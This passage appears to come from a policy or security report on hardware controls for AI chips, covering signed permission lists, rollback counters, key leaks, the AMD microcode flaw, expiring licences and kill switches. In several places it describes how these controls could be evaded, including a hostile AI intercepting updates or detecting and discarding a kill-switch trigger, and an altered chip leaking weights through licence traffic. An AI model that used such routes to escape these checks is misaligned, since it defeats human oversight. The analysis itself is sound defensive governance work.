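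Recomputation also can't show that the accelerator did nothing else, because a kernel could return the correct product while doing undeclared work. If the accelerator reliably follows its instructions, the guarantee processor can check for such work by reading each kernel as it arrives, but then it has to understand the kernel's code. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding up all the verified work and comparing it with the chips' total capacity, to show that too little remained for a forbidden project. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that this accounting has a gap because training programs often compute the same thing twice to save memory. A run that a developer declares as 10²⁵ operations might therefore have used 1.5 × 10²⁵.

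Petrie and Aarne distinguish static declarations, which describe the whole computation in advance, from dynamic ones, which describe each operation as it happens. Static declarations let the guarantee processor refuse a workload before any of it runs. They suit a model that performs the same steps for every input, but not one like OLMoE, which chooses sub-networks for each token as it runs. Dynamic declarations can handle models like OLMoE, and they avoid the limits that Rice's theorem places on predicting what a program will do. But the processor might check the accumulated record only periodically, so a forbidden workload could run for a while before it was stopped.

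The library alone would exclude very little, since it must contain matrix multiplication, which nearly all AI work uses. Most of the restriction would come from rules about the whole compute graph. Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example limits the total number of operations that contribute to a model. Each interlock keeps a separate count for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data and attaches these counts to whatever it sends.

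The counts have to be separate to avoid counting work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true total is 3,000. For a million accelerators, the separate counts take up only about 30 megabytes.

A developer could still try to pass off the output of one run as ordinary input data for the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring an auditor to vouch for outside data, or requiring a waiting period before the data can be used. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take about 30 months. Either rule would also delay honest developers with new data.

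Most rules would need much more information about the graph than a few counts. Petrie and Aarne guess that an accelerator runs about ten kernels a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe, or 10 kilobytes a second. That comes to a gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators working together and 10 gigabytes a second for a million, which is more than a solid-state drive can write. They conclude that no single device could store the whole graph, so the guarantee processors would have to split the analysis.

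The estimate of ten kernels a second looks far too low for at least some workloads. Vellaisamy and colleagues counted about 9,300 kernel launches per token for OLMoE, so even one token a second would require more than 900 times the estimated rate. Compression would greatly reduce the data rate, because most launches repeat one of a few hundred kernels. Still, the estimate of a gigabyte a second is probably closer to a minimum than to a typical value.

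### Access only through an approved framework

Another option is to make developers use the accelerator through a framework that offers only certain functions. If the framework had no function for data-dependent loops, for example, developers could only run workloads that the checker can analyse in advance. The framework could also require developers to enter a model's size and number of layers before training, which would make a limit on either easy to enforce. Petrie and Aarne note that leaving out forbidden functions avoids false alarms, since the system doesn't have to infer what a workload is.

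Developers have to adapt their methods to the framework. Researchers who write their own kernels would probably be limited most, because an unusual idea may need a function that the framework lacks. Adapting PyTorch would be easier than building a framework from scratch, but its designers did not intend it as a security barrier, and its code might contain vulnerabilities.

A framework is ordinary software, and anyone who controls the host can replace it. Petrie and Aarne describe how secure environments on current processors can prove which software ran, but this doesn't prevent a developer from running something else. The restriction works only if the accelerator accepts nothing except the approved framework's output, which requires an interlock or a similar mechanism.

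### Lists of approved models and workloads

An authority could also approve complete workloads, so the checker would not have to judge what a program does. In the "allow list operation stack" that Scher and Thiergart describe, an international authority would certify a use, such as running Meta's Llama 70B model on a particular NVIDIA server, and issue the exact GPU code for it. The chips would run only approved code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a flexHEG device could enforce this.

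Approving code doesn't determine which model runs. Code for Llama 70B should work with any weights arranged in the same way, including those of a version retrained to answer harmful requests. To approve a specific model, the list would also need a digest of its weights, and the device would have to check the weights when they enter memory and prevent later changes.

Scher and Thiergart also mention a finer-grained option, in which a device classifies workloads using an "allow" or "disallow" list of mathematical operations. They don't choose between the two, and they call for more research on which classification methods are practical and hard to fool. A "disallow" list would interfere less with new research. But as they observe, training and inference both consist of basic arithmetic, so it is unclear which operations the list could forbid without blocking permitted work. Approving whole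 workloads avoids that problem but requires far more approvals.

Petrie and colleagues propose a compromise to reduce the burden. Authorities could sign popular models and common simulations as safe, and any device could run these permanently, even without a licence. Most chips that serve models to the public could then operate using only these approved workloads, and only developers would need permission for general computing. But people may discover a model's harmful uses long after its release, when nobody can withdraw the approval.

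A forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes something similar for openly published models. A GPU would load a model's weights only if the model had a safety certificate, much as browsers expect a certificate from a website. The post also raises several objections. It isn't clear who would issue the certificates, and nobody yet knows how to establish that a model is safe. Certificates could instead confirm only that the weights are the developer's originals, but GPUs would then also block harmless modified versions made by researchers and hobbyists.

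The author therefore suggests requiring certificates only for dangerously powerful models. The GPU would need some way to recognize a powerful model that has no certificate, perhaps by its size. The post proposes putting the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's software, but anyone who could modify the driver might remove it. One reader recommends building the check into the chip, as Apple does to block unapproved software. The author has built a proof of concept using a security feature of AMD's server processors. He or she thinks the harder question is why NVIDIA would restrict what its customers can run.

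Proposals for international agreements fairly often include official approval of workloads. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Four would require an authority's approval before training, and only two would restrict the chips' speed or number formats. Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on known chips to hold up fairly well, and they see hidden chips as the weak point. An approved list has no effect on a chip that doesn't check it. The paper cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

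### Prototypes and timetables

Researchers have built parts of this system. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could take detailed power measurements, and the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing signed records of how a developer trained a model. The 2026 power studies add evidence that a checker can recognize some kinds of work. But these projects only observe or record workloads, and none of them lets a guarantee processor refuse one. The library of checkable operations is still a proposal. Petrie and Aarne estimate that creating the description language and the checks would take about 20 person-years, and that building tools to translate existing kernels into that language would take another four.

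The timetable has slipped. The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an early estimate of about 18 months of concerted work. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but expected a project costing $10 million to $100 million to take two to four years even if integration went smoothly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) still cites their estimate that the technology might take "several years". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the view that remote enforcement through hardware is "highly speculative" and "unproven".

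Even a finished design would take time to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to build flexHEG into all leading accelerators, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Some features might fit existing hardware, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

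## How a new list is issued and an old one withdrawn

Mistakes in a hard-wired permission list can't be corrected, and the list goes out of date as AI methods change. An updatable list avoids both problems, but it lets attackers get around the limits by making the chip accept a more permissive list, without having to defeat the circuits that enforce it.

Being able to change a chip after sale has proved valuable on ordinary processors. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let programs read data they should not have had access to. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues, 2020) notes that Intel's response included microcode updates. Much of the protection came from changes to operating systems and other software, but some defences against Spectre relied on new processor controls, which microcode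 added to chips already in use.

### From version 6 to version 7

A digital signature usually protects updates. The issuer signs each new list with a private key, and the chip accepts only lists whose signatures it can verify with the matching public key. The public key can't produce signatures. In WADJET, by contrast, the gate and the authority share one secret key, so anyone who extracted it from the gate could approve jobs.

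Suppose the 16-operation chip described earlier runs start-up code from read-only memory before any other program. Version 6 of its list permits everything except MATMUL and SETLIST, so the operation register holds 1001 1111 1111 1111. The issuer then discovers that operation 9, which copies blocks of memory, can overwrite another program's data. Version 7 also blocks operation 9, so the new list is 1001 1101 1111 1111.

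1. **Sign.** The issuer puts the 16 bits and the version number in one file and signs the whole file. If the signature covered only the 16 bits, an attacker could put a new number on an old list.
2. **Deliver.** The owner copies the file to the machine's ordinary storage. The storage doesn't have to be secure, because any change to the file makes the signature invalid.
3. **Check the key.** At the next start, the start-up code reads the public key that came with the file and computes its digest. The result has to match a digest that the manufacturer recorded in the chip's fuses. A digest takes up only about 32 bytes, much less than most public keys.
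4. **Check the signature.** The code uses the public key to confirm that the issuer signed exactly this file.
5. **Check the version.** The code compares the number 7 with a counter in the chip, which stands at 6. It refuses any file with a number lower than the counter.
6. **Load the list.** The code writes the 16 bits with SETLIST. The new list switches SETLIST off, so later programs can't change it.
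7. **Raise the counter.** The counter goes from 6 to 7 and can never go down.

The table shows what the chip does with the files it might receive after that.

| File presented at start-up | Signature | Version check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | Valid | 7 equals the counter | The chip loads it |
| Version 6 | Valid | 6 is lower than the counter | The chip refuses it |
| Version 6, relabelled as version 8 | Invalid | Not reached | The chip refuses it |
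| A genuine version 8 | Valid | 8 is higher than the counter | The chip loads it and raises the counter to 8 |

The signature on version 6 stays valid after the issuer withdraws that version, because a signature shows only that the issuer once approved the list. Only the counter shows that the approval is out of date, so it must keep its value when the power is lost, unlike the job number in WADJET's gate, which a reset clears.

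Hostile software could delete version 7 from storage and offer the chip only version 6. The chip would then have no acceptable list, and under Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default it should permit nothing. The attacker could stop the machine this way but not loosen its restrictions.

Rollback protection also applies to the issuer. If version 7 turns out to block something essential, the issuer can't return the chip to version 6 and has to sign a version 8 with version 6's contents. To reduce the risk that a faulty list leaves a machine unusable, some designs raise the counter only after the machine has started successfully under the new list, so version 6 still works until then.

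The counter can also run out. If it is a row of 32 fuses and each new version uses one, the chip can accept monthly updates for less than three years. Issuers can save fuses by raising the counter only when an older list has become dangerous, not when a new version merely adds permissions.

A more serious gap is that the counter protects only chips that have installed version 7. An owner who prefers version 6 can decline to install version 7, and an AI system in control of the host computer could intercept the file. The chip cannot detect that a newer list exists, so it will keep using version 6 unless its permission to use that version expires.

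Petrie and Aarne report that attackers with physical access to a chip can disturb its power supply during the signature check, which can make the check pass if the device has no protection against this. This weakness matters if the list is meant to restrain the chip's owner, who has physical access, but much less if it is meant to restrain software.

On chips already in use, the fuses and read-only memory usually recognize only the manufacturer's key. The manufacturer could sign firmware that also accepts lists from an outside issuer, but it could later sign firmware that rejects them, and the issuer could not prevent this. An issuer that must be independent of the manufacturer therefore needs its own key in the hardware.

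### When the signing key leaks

Anyone who obtains the private key can sign a list that permits everything. They can also give it a very high version number, such as 1,000, and any chip that accepts it will then refuse the issuer's genuine version 8. Recovery therefore requires a different key, which the designers have to provide for before they make the chip.

One way to prepare for a leaked signing key is to give each chip several public keys. The chip's fuses could store digests of four keys, with an extra fuse to cancel each one. If private key 1 leaked, the issuer would sign version 8 of the list with key 2 and include an order to cancel key 1. The chip should accept such an order only if it is signed with one of the other keys or with several together, because otherwise the thief could use key 1 to cancel the rest. The issuer also has to store the private keys in separate places.

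The issuer can also keep the most important key out of daily use. The chip recognizes a root key, which the issuer stores offline and uses only to approve the working keys that sign the lists. When a working key leaks, the issuer approves a new one and raises a counter that makes the chip refuse the old one. A leak of the root key is as damaging as before, but it should be less likely.

A chip could also require several signatures. Petrie and Aarne want a flexHEG device to accept an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have authorized it. If a chip required signatures from three out of five, a thief with one key could not issue a list, and the other four signers could still approve a replacement key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also recommends approval by several parties, but to keep any one party from abusing a system that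 can enforce rules as well as check them.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. New signers could then replace old ones without new hardware. But a single forged update of this kind would give an attacker permanent control, so it should require more signatures than an ordinary change to the list. Petrie and Aarne's proposal would allow this, since different types of update could need different approvals.

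In 2023, criminals published files stolen from MSI, a maker of motherboards and laptops. The files included private keys for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a machine's firmware at start-up against a key digest in its fuses. MSI could use new keys in later products, but the chips in machines already sold had no spare key, and nobody could change their fuses.

Even with a good recovery procedure, a stolen key still works on any chip that hasn't cancelled it. An owner who wants the more permissive list has no reason to install the cancellation.

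### The flaw in AMD's microcode check

Signatures also fail if the code that checks them is wrong. AMD's processors are meant to accept new microcode only if AMD has signed it, but in February 2025 Google and AMD disclosed a flaw that had let Google's engineers load microcode AMD never signed. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's advisory.

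The cause was how the processors computed digests. The check is sound only if nobody can find different contents with the same digest. Hash functions designed for this purpose don't depend on a secret. AMD instead used a function designed for people who already share a secret key, and it offers no such protection against someone who knows the key.

Every processor needed the same key for the check, so an attacker who recovered it from one processor could attack all the others that used it. Google later reported, in an account Solar Designer quotes in a second message, that the key was an example from a public NIST document and that AMD had used it in several generations of processors. The effect was much like leaking the signing key, though AMD's private key had stayed secret.

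The flaw affected the first four generations of AMD's Zen processors, and AMD added the fifth to the list of affected processors in April 2025. An attacker needed administrator privileges on the machine, outside any virtual machine, to use the flaw. Those privileges are hard for an intruder to get, but the owner already has them, and an AI system that had taken over the host might have little trouble getting them.

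In Google's demonstration, the forged update made the instruction that supplies random numbers always return 4, but mark the number as invalid so that properly written programs would ignore it. A forged update could presumably also undermine a permission list that depends on microcode. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces AMD's statement that it had received no reports of the attack on any system.

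AMD's repair replaced the checking routine with one that uses a secure hash function. A forged update that loaded first at start-up could have defeated the repair, so AMD also updated its security processor, a separate component on the chip, to put the new routine in place before the main processor cores can try to load microcode. A chip with a single check in read-only memory, and no other trusted component to correct it, could not have been repaired this way.

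The fix took months to reach everyone. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December. In January 2025, a computer maker accidentally revealed the flaw in the description of a firmware update. Google and AMD disclosed it publicly on 3 February. AMD's bulletin listed April 2025 as the target date for fixing its newest server chips and May for one line of embedded chips.

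An attacker might also try to undo the repair by going back to an older version. When news of the flaw first leaked, a reader of the mailing list asked whether this would work, and Tavis Ormandy, one of the engineers who found the flaw, replied that he wasn't sure yet. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, warned that attackers could use the documented microcode rollback method to make systems vulnerable again.

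AMD lets a customer who rents a protected virtual machine request a signed report from the processor that shows whether the fix is active. A regulator could use similar reports to find chips that still run version 6 of a permission list after version 7 comes out. The reports would not make the owner install version 7, but the regulator could treat a missing or outdated report as a violation.

### The signature method is also a fixed choice

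Spare keys don't help if someone breaks the signature method itself. The code in read-only memory implements a particular method, and every key it accepts is for that method. Many chips use RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number, or elliptic curves, which rely on the difficulty of a different problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems and compute the private key from the public one.

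AI is now a second reason for concern. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software would not remove them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithms in the statement and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any chip's signature check is affected.

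The one public hint comes from Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says he was briefed. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). If he is right, the problem could extend to many start-up checks. AMD's microcode check, for example, uses an RSA key.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, in the first half of 2027. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the new standards, which rest on different mathematics. Most software can make this change through an update, but a chip whose read-only code can check only RSA signatures cannot, unless its designers left room for a second method.

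The NSA (2026), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, warned on 2 December that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the fixed keys and code that start the chain of checks) may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that the wrong choice could require costly hardware replacement. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for those networks must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order has also moved the deadline for the rest of the federal government from 2035 to 2030.

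A signature method has to stay secure for the life of the chip, and accelerators stay in use for years. A forged signature is useless once no chip accepts it, so signatures are in this respect less exposed than encrypted messages, which an eavesdropper can store today and read once the encryption is broken.

The case for post-quantum signatures in new chips is therefore strong, but it doesn't settle which one to use. NIST's main standard, ML-DSA, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum method for attacking certain lattice problems, which the joint statement describes as unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concluded that using the method against ML-DSA would take vastly more computation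 than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Ryan (2026) agrees in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

CIRG nevertheless expects improvements to the attack in the near future, though it is unclear whether they will reduce the computation it takes in practice. In July, Claude had already helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no production system used, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). A chip designer choosing a method in 2026 has to allow for more results like these over the life of the chip.

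Hash-based signatures rely on the difficulty of reversing a digest, rather than on lattices or factoring. In the simplest version, which Leslie Lamport published in 1979, the signer creates two secret random numbers for each of the 256 bits in a file's digest. The public key consists of the digests of all 512 numbers. To sign the file, the signer reveals one number from each pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The chip computes the digests of the revealed numbers and compares them with the public key. A forger would have to find an unrevealed number from its digest.

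A Lamport key can safely sign only one file, because a second signature would reveal more of its secret numbers. Newer versions combine many such keys under one short public key. The signatures are often several kilobytes, much larger than elliptic-curve signatures, but this hardly matters for a list that a chip loads once at start-up. The method still depends on a sound hash function, which AMD's check lacked.

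A more cautious design would require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. CIRG encourages such hybrids and recommends systems whose methods can be replaced quickly. The second recommendation is harder to follow in a chip. The manufacturer could put the checking method in updatable firmware, but a fixed method would still have to verify that firmware. If the fixed method failed, an attacker could replace everything that depends on it.

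### Replacing hardware while AI changes

If the fixed part fails, or was never there, the remedy is new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate how long it would take to build a change into all leading accelerators, and how long older ones would take to fall out of use at the frontier. Their estimates add up to between 3.7 and 7.9 years from when the manufacturer begins active work. If that work began in December 2026, the process would end between the middle of 2030 and late 2034.

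The second part of the estimate depends on rapid growth. It uses figures from Epoch AI on how quickly new generations of NVIDIA chips have overtaken older ones in total computing power. If that growth slowed, the old chips would matter for longer.

Adding a separate device to existing servers would be faster. Baker and colleagues think external monitors may be the best way to adapt insecure AI chips that would otherwise need replacing, although the strongest versions also need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Most of these devices monitor work without blocking it.

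AI arithmetic has changed substantially within a period of that length. In March 2022, when large models were usually trained with 16-bit numbers, NVIDIA announced the H100, its first data-centre GPU with tensor cores for 8-bit floating-point numbers. By December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, announced in March 2024, added a 4-bit floating-point format, and in 2025 NVIDIA reported training a model with 12 billion weights mostly in 4-bit arithmetic.

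The instructions changed too. The H100 introduced a new tensor-core instruction for large matrix multiplications, and Blackwell's data-centre chips replaced it with tcgen05.mma. If designers had begun work on a permission list in March 2022, chips carrying it would have displaced older accelerators between late 2025 and early 2030, based on Petrie and Aarne's range. A list limited to the instructions and number formats of 2022 would by then have blocked the fastest arithmetic on new chips.

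Obsolescence is a weaker objection to a hard-wired list that covers single instructions on one model of chip, because the list becomes obsolete no faster than the circuits it controls. An H100, for example, has no circuits for four-bit tensor-core arithmetic, so adding that operation to its list would achieve nothing. Mistakes in the list are the bigger problem, such as the undocumented overlap between four-bit and eight-bit instructions on Blackwell.

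Lists of approved kernels go out of date much faster, because programmers keep finding new uses for the same circuits. OpenAI released GPT-oss in August 2025 with most of its weights in a four-bit format. It runs on an H100 because its kernels convert the weights to 16-bit numbers before multiplying them. A kernel list from 2022 would have needed new entries, while an instruction list could have stayed the same. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, first appeared in 2022 and had two major new versions by mid-2024.

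How safely a list can be updated depends partly on whether it covers instructions or kernels. An issuer might need to revise an instruction list only once per chip generation, or when someone finds a mistake, so it could keep its signing keys offline and bring several signers together each time. An issuer of kernel lists would have to sign new entries every week or even every day, probably with an automated system connected to a network, and keys would be much easier to steal from that system.

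## Permissions that expire, and who may renew them

Without an expiry date, an owner can keep an old permission list by never installing the new one. If the chip's permission to run lapses after a set amount of work, the issuer can withdraw an old list by refusing to renew it.

O'Gara and colleagues compare such licences to temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a certain number of operations or memory transfers. Once these are used up, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the owner gets another licence. Proponents call this offline licensing because the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Someone can carry the licence to it on a storage device.

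### Thousands of small switches

Petrie's embedded off-switch, published in September 2025, places thousands of small circuits called security blocks across an accelerator. Each block does a minor but necessary task, such as performing additions or using the first bit of the data's address to send it left or right at a junction in the chip's internal network. A block without a valid licence stops doing its task, and any computation that depends on it fails.

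A renewal has five steps.

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, known as a nonce, that it will use only once. The chip passes this number to the issuer, probably through the owner.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs the number with its private key. The result is the licence.
3. The block verifies the signature with a public key built into its wiring, and confirms that the licence is for the number it generated.
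4. The block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
5. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

A block that handled one operation per clock cycle at 1.7 gigahertz would perform about 150 trillion operations in a day, so a one-day licence would add roughly that many to its allowance. Because the allowance is measured in operations rather than time, the same licence lasts ten days if the chip is busy only a tenth of the time.

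The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, which take two licences a day for five years. That comes to 3.65 trillion licences, and the chance that a new number matches one of them is about one in 10²⁶. (Petrie's own figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic slip, which makes no practical difference.)

An attacker usually needs only one weakness, but bypassing one of these blocks achieves very little while the others remain disabled. On an H100, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the chip. Petrie suggests placing each block's security transistors right beside the ones that do useful work, so that trying to cut out the security transistors would risk destroying the others. The blocks could also run their checks at random times, so that one well-timed voltage pulse could not disrupt them all.

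Identical blocks share any flaw in their design, though. The main version has elliptic-curve signatures wired in, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found may affect them. Petrie therefore proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography.

A block of that last kind stores 10,000 secret bits, which the issuer also knows. For each licence, the block picks 50 of them at random, and the licence must contain their values. After about 100 licences, an owner who had recorded every answer would know at most half the bits. To forge the next licence, the owner would have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which could take up to 34 million attempts. With a one-second delay after each, trying them all would take about a year. However, someone with laboratory equipment could extract the secrets from these blocks, whereas the main design stores only a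 public key.

### Why a silent chip has to stop

A chip could instead run normally until it received a signed command to stop. Petrie rejects this because nobody can reliably send a command to a chip in an unknown location, behind shielding and off the internet. A smuggler could keep using the chip by keeping it disconnected. With expiring licences, disconnecting the chip doesn't help, because it needs a message to keep working. Petrie calls this design a dead man's switch, the term for a control that stops a train if the driver lets go.

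The drawback is that an issuer that wants to stop a chip has to wait until its allowance runs out, and the owner can make the allowance last longer by running the chip slowly. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that honest owners have time to repair a broken connection, but a dangerous AI system could also keep running for days. Licences that lasted minutes would stop it sooner, but a network failure of a few minutes would then also stop honest owners' chips.

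Unlike a permission list, an expiring licence limits how many operations a chip executes, not which ones. The licensing blocks count operations without checking their purpose, so a trillion additions use up the same allowance in a weather forecast as in a forbidden training run. Until the allowance runs out, software can do anything the chip can do.

The two methods could work together. If each licence specified a minimum list version, a chip with version 6 would reject a licence that required version 7, and would stop once its allowance ran out. Petrie mentions a more ambitious combination as future work, with licences that cover only specific model weights or approved workloads. That would need much more than the present blocks, because a circuit that routes data by one bit of an address cannot identify which model the data belongs to.

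### A firmware version and a switch with a trigger

New chip designs take years to reach most data centres. Petrie's earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, would put the licence check in firmware and deliver it as an update. Existing chips could potentially support it within a year if they already have firmware verification, rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Because the scheme relies on essentially a single check, it is vulnerable to physical attack. Petrie argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The legal powers and approval process would be the same as for a hardware version, so a regulator could begin with firmware and switch later.

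*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an even cheaper starting point. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and memory accesses, and a licence could set their maximum values. But the counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them, so the paper rates this option the weakest against a determined attacker. It classes on-chip counting in general, including Petrie's blocks, as plausible but without working prototypes.

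Forzani's Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), came closer to a working circuit but used the opposite default. Its module lets a GPU run normally until a trusted monitor outside the GPU sends a trigger, then disables the GPU or slows it down, as the throttling circuits described earlier would. The trigger is a 64-byte encrypted message. The module authenticates it with a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject repeats.

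Software has no interface to the module, which monitors data moving from the GPU's cache to main memory and acts when it finds a valid trigger. The trigger therefore has to get into the memory of the machine it is meant to stop, where a hostile AI system might intercept it. Forzani tried hiding the trigger in ordinary sentences. A language model turns the sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a special kernel recovers the trigger from those numbers.

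The disguise doesn't work well yet. Forzani found that a standard measure of text predictability can pick out the disguised sentences, and that the decoding kernel runs differently from normal workloads. An AI system that recognized either sign could discard the message and continue operating.

Forzani wrote the module in the code from which engineers generate circuits and tested it with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. It accepted genuine triggers, rejected repeated ones and switched the limit on and off correctly. It would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Checking a trigger takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at 1.4 gigahertz, whereas a licence takes hours or days to run out. That speed helps only if the trigger reaches the chip, so the design suits an owner monitoring its own data centre much better than a regulator looking for smuggled chips.

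### Three signatures out of five

Whoever issues the licences can stop every chip that depends on them. Petrie therefore recommends requiring several signatures on each licence. A chip could also require several signatures before accepting a new list of operations.

Suppose a manufacturer, two governments, an international agency and an independent laboratory each hold one key, and chips accept a licence only if it has at least three valid signatures. A rogue party then needs two accomplices to approve a forbidden use. But any three parties can block a licence by refusing to sign, because the other two cannot provide enough signatures. In general, if a chip requires k signatures out of n, any k parties can approve a licence and any n − k + 1 can block it.

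The table shows how this works for five parties if a thief has a 10% chance of obtaining each key, each party has a 10% chance of refusing or being unreachable, and these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Parties that can block | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that too few parties sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
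| 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Real risks would not be independent. Allied governments might refuse together, and a break in the signature method could expose all five keys at once.

Raising k, the number of signatures required, protects against a rogue issuer but makes a needed change easier to block. Suppose chips accept a new list of permitted operations only if four of five parties sign it, and researchers discover that one permitted operation is dangerous. Two parties that profit from that operation can refuse to sign a list that bans it, and the operation stays permitted on every chip. If the chips also need four signatures to renew their licences, the same two parties can shut down all the chips by refusing to sign the renewals.

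To reduce this risk, a chip might require only two signatures to remove an operation from the list but four to add one. Two parties could then remove operations that everyone else needs, but that may be better than allowing a dangerous one if the list exists to prevent a catastrophe.

If three of the five keys were lost, nobody could issue another licence, and every chip would stop working permanently once its allowance ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from loss or theft.

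### Arguments over who should hold the keys

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies. Either could approve or refuse renewals based on current risks, legal status and compliance with safety rules, even for chips sold years earlier. Petrie gives the example of a leading AI company discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can create biological weapons. Governments would then want to stop that work quickly, including on chips whose location they don't know. Petrie doesn't settle who should decide, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement.

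Chipmakers have objected strongly. In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA's GPUs are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. He accepts optional software that the customer controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, but compares a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

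His historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to obtain the keys. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption without giving the government access. The episode is also a warning to regulators that people may get around a control they resent.

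Reber's argument fits Forzani's module better than Petrie's licensing scheme. Someone who stole the secret key from Forzani's module could forge triggers and shut down any chip that shared the key. Someone who stole Petrie's signing keys could only issue more licences, which would let chips run that should have stopped. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or cut off the licensing service. Petrie's scheme could also be public and open to inspection, whereas much of Reber's case is against secret access. But it still has a single point of failure, because the chip's thousands of independent blocks all depend on the same issuers.

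The most practical objection may concern outages. Petrie would deal with a failed network by issuing licences that last for days and, in an emergency, sending new ones by satellite or on storage devices. That doesn't cover a power failure, because each block's allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts. A data centre that lost power would need new licences for every block before it could resume work, even if it had renewed them an hour earlier. If the network had failed too, its chips would stay off until someone delivered licences by another route.

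Renewals could also leak information. An issuer that knows which owner is asking can estimate how much work that owner's chips are doing from how often they need licences. At each renewal, every chip also has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which Petrie acknowledges may worry operators of data centres deliberately cut off from outside networks. For 100,000 chips, this comes to about a gigabyte. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a secretly altered chip could use them to smuggle out the weights of a small model. Petrie's defence against altered chips is to audit the design and take apart a sample of finished chips.

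Foreign buyers have a further reason to refuse. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) links Reber's statement to a summons from a Chinese regulator. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China had demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, the chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that one existed. A licensing scheme would officially give foreigners the power to stop a buyer's chips. Giving the buyer's government one of five keys would not protect it, because any three of the other four parties could still block renewal. It would need three keys on its own side, which would also let it approve whatever it liked.

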